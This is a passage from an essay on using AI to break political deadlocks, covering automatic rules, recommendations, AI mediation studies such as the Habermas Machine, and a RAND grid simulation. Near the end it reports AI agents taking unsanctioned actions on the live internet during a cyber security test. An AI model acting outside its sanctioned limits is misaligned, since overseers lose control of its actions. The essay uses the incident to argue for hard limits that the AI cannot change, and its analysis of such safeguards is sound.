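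These are good arguments for having some way to break a deadlock, but a coin toss is just as quick and even harder to lobby. A machine is better than a coin only if it makes a better choice, and for many deadlocks nobody can define "better" without taking a side. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) points out that no established science determines which goal a society should optimise. A system may predict exactly how many minutes a bus passenger saves and a driver loses, but it still needs a number for how much each minute counts.

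Whoever supplies that number largely decides the result. RAND gives the example of a grid controller told to maximise performance, which might divert electricity from older, less efficient homes. The people in those homes would lose power just as if a hostile council had voted for it, even though the controller had no political motive.

How serious this objection is depends on whether people ask the machine to apply a rule they have approved, recommend one, help them agree, or choose freely.

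### Applying an approved rule

After the 1920 census, the US Congress failed for most of a decade to redistribute seats in the House of Representatives, partly because rural members did not want to lose seats to the growing cities. In 1929 it passed a law to make redistribution automatic after each census. Officials now apply a formula, so members do not have to vote for their own states to lose seats.

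Automation ended that deadlock, but politicians still had to choose the formula. When Congress chose the present one in 1941, the main alternative would have moved one seat from Arkansas to Michigan. Members split almost entirely by party, and the Democrats, who dominated Arkansas, favoured the formula that gave it the seat. The advantage of automation is that the same formula has applied ever since, whichever party it helps.

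People can also settle the weights by deliberating. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, doctors and officials in the United States worked out a new formula for allocating donated kidneys. The formula weighs ten variables, and medical practitioners and patient groups praised it widely, but it took 20 years to develop. A town that wants a formula ready for its next deadlock has to start beforehand, while nobody knows whom the formula will favour.

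### Recommending

Between 1977 and 1988 the United States closed no major military base, because every base had a member of Congress to defend it. Congress then let independent commissions draw up lists of closures, each of which would take effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. Congress rejected none of the five lists drawn up between 1988 and 2005.

A machine's recommendation could work the same way, taking effect unless a majority objects. But a deadlocked council can't form a majority, so in practice the machine would decide. The commissioners at least held hearings and had to defend their list in public. If the recommendation doesn't take effect by default, any faction that dislikes it can ignore it, and the council stays evenly split.

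A more useful system would show the council what its disagreement depends on. In the invented town, the least-cost rule moves the cuts from South to North once South's outage cost passes $5,000 per megawatt-hour. If a program reported this threshold, the council could debate one number instead of competing rules, and its majority votes would be less likely to cycle among the options. The councillors would still have to decide what price to put on the danger to patients, or whether to price it at all.

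### Helping people agree

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind and their colleagues published a study of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom worked on it, describe the method. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

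Participants showed a clear but modest preference for the machine's statements over those of human mediators, at slightly more than 56%, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards. The machine took seconds, while a person needed several minutes.

Most of the machine's advantage came from the simulated election, so the choice of voting rule matters. Tessler and colleagues note that a designer could adjust the rule to give a minority more influence. After processing the critiques, the system already gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. South might welcome the extra weight, but the rest of the town would want to know about it before accepting the result.

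These groups had nothing to divide. All three blocs in the town could endorse a statement that power cuts should be fair, affordable and safe for patients, but the operator would still not know which breaker to open. In a deadlock over an operating rule, the mediator would have to help people agree on settings, which is harder than agreeing on a statement.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups had to allocate money among charities. Members were as satisfied without an AI facilitator as with one, and felt about equally heard. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) tested an AI facilitator that had learned its own instructions. It did about as well as an expert baseline while using 29% fewer words, but the two were tested in separate studies, so groups were not randomly assigned between them.

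AI may help more when members disagree because they know different things. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 92 groups of three chose among candidates, one of whom was objectively the best. Facilitating the whole group worked better for bringing out information about the best candidate, while facilitating members individually worked better for turning limited information into the right choice. Some public deadlocks partly involve this kind of disagreement. Jackson's councillors could have used help checking whether the mayor's preferred contract was 32% cheaper, but they could still have disagreed about how much the saving mattered.

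A mediator can also look for trades. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) gave human and AI mediators the same instructions for disputes between a buyer and a seller over a refund, reviews and apologies. Each party first divided 100 points among the issues, so the mediator could see whether one cared mainly about the refund and the other about the reviews. On a council, the drivers' side might accept more green time for buses in return for cheaper parking.

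Even a good mediator can be wrong to aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. A council does not need consensus to adopt a rule, and two factions that understand their disagreement may do better to put it to the voters than to sign a vague text. The first 30 days of the three-stage design are a sensible time to try an AI mediator, because the old rule still applies and either side can reject the draft.

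*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, so that people don't have to keep reading and replying as a discussion develops. This could let residents with no free evenings take part. But if they never read what their representatives have agreed to, the system is close to choosing for them.

### Choosing freely

A machine with a free choice would select a rule without an approved formula or anyone's consent to the result. This gives factions the strongest reason to provoke a deadlock. Suppose a council of nine needs six votes to adopt a load-shedding rule, and the machine decides if no rule gets six. Any four members can block a decision. If those four favour the least-cost rule and expect the machine to choose it, they can impose it on the other five by voting against everything else.

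Making the machine's choice unpredictable would remove that incentive, but the town would then be deciding by lottery, even if the machine explained each choice at length. A good explanation also would not tell residents whom to blame. Caputo distinguishes the reasons for a public decision from the official or institution responsible for it, and outsiders need to know both. Better AI may help with the reasons, but residents cannot vote it out, and the councillors who caused the deadlock can say that they did not choose the rule.

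A RAND simulation of a power grid gives a technical reason for caution. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) modelled generators and the companies that buy power for consumers as operators taking turns to choose how much to produce or consume. They usually picked a profitable option but occasionally made a poor choice. The simulation used no real AI. In the main experiment, operators with "AI" could choose from every possible option, while the others could consider only options close to what they were already doing.

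The researchers simulated each combination 50 times, for 1,000 steps. With three AI-equipped operators of each type, the grid reached its best performance fairly quickly and was relatively stable. With six or more of each, a growing number of runs fell to a much worse level and tended to stay there. One bad choice from a wide range of options could disrupt the grid more than the next operator could correct.

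The operators without AI struggled to follow the others, but they also seemed to steady the grid, because they could make only small mistakes, which others could repair. When the researchers limited the AI-equipped operators to small changes too, the grid settled at a stable level below its best.

This evidence is limited because the paper had not gone through formal peer review, it tested one algorithm, and its researchers could not fully reproduce the model they started from. Three other possible advantages of AI, including faster decisions and more reliable communication, did not cause the same decline. Still, the result suggests that the range of a machine's choices may matter more than its speed. During a deadlock over the bus route, a town could let the controller vary the extra green time between eight and 12 seconds as traffic changes, but not set it to zero.

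Such a limit works only if the system keeps to it. The British government's AI Security Institute reports that in July 2026 AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber security test. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the models were not on sale in the configurations the institute used, and it urges caution in interpreting the incident. An agent in a cyber security test is very different from a traffic controller, but a town would still be unwise to rely on written instructions alone. It could put the limits in a separate, simpler device that the AI cannot change.

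Taking the power back from the machine may be the hardest part. If the nine councillors cannot find six votes for a rule, they may not find six to end the machine's authority either, and the four who like its choices have no reason to help. The council would also get out of practice at making the decision, as operators do with manual control. Any choice the machine makes should therefore expire automatically on a fixed date, and another deadlock should not renew it.
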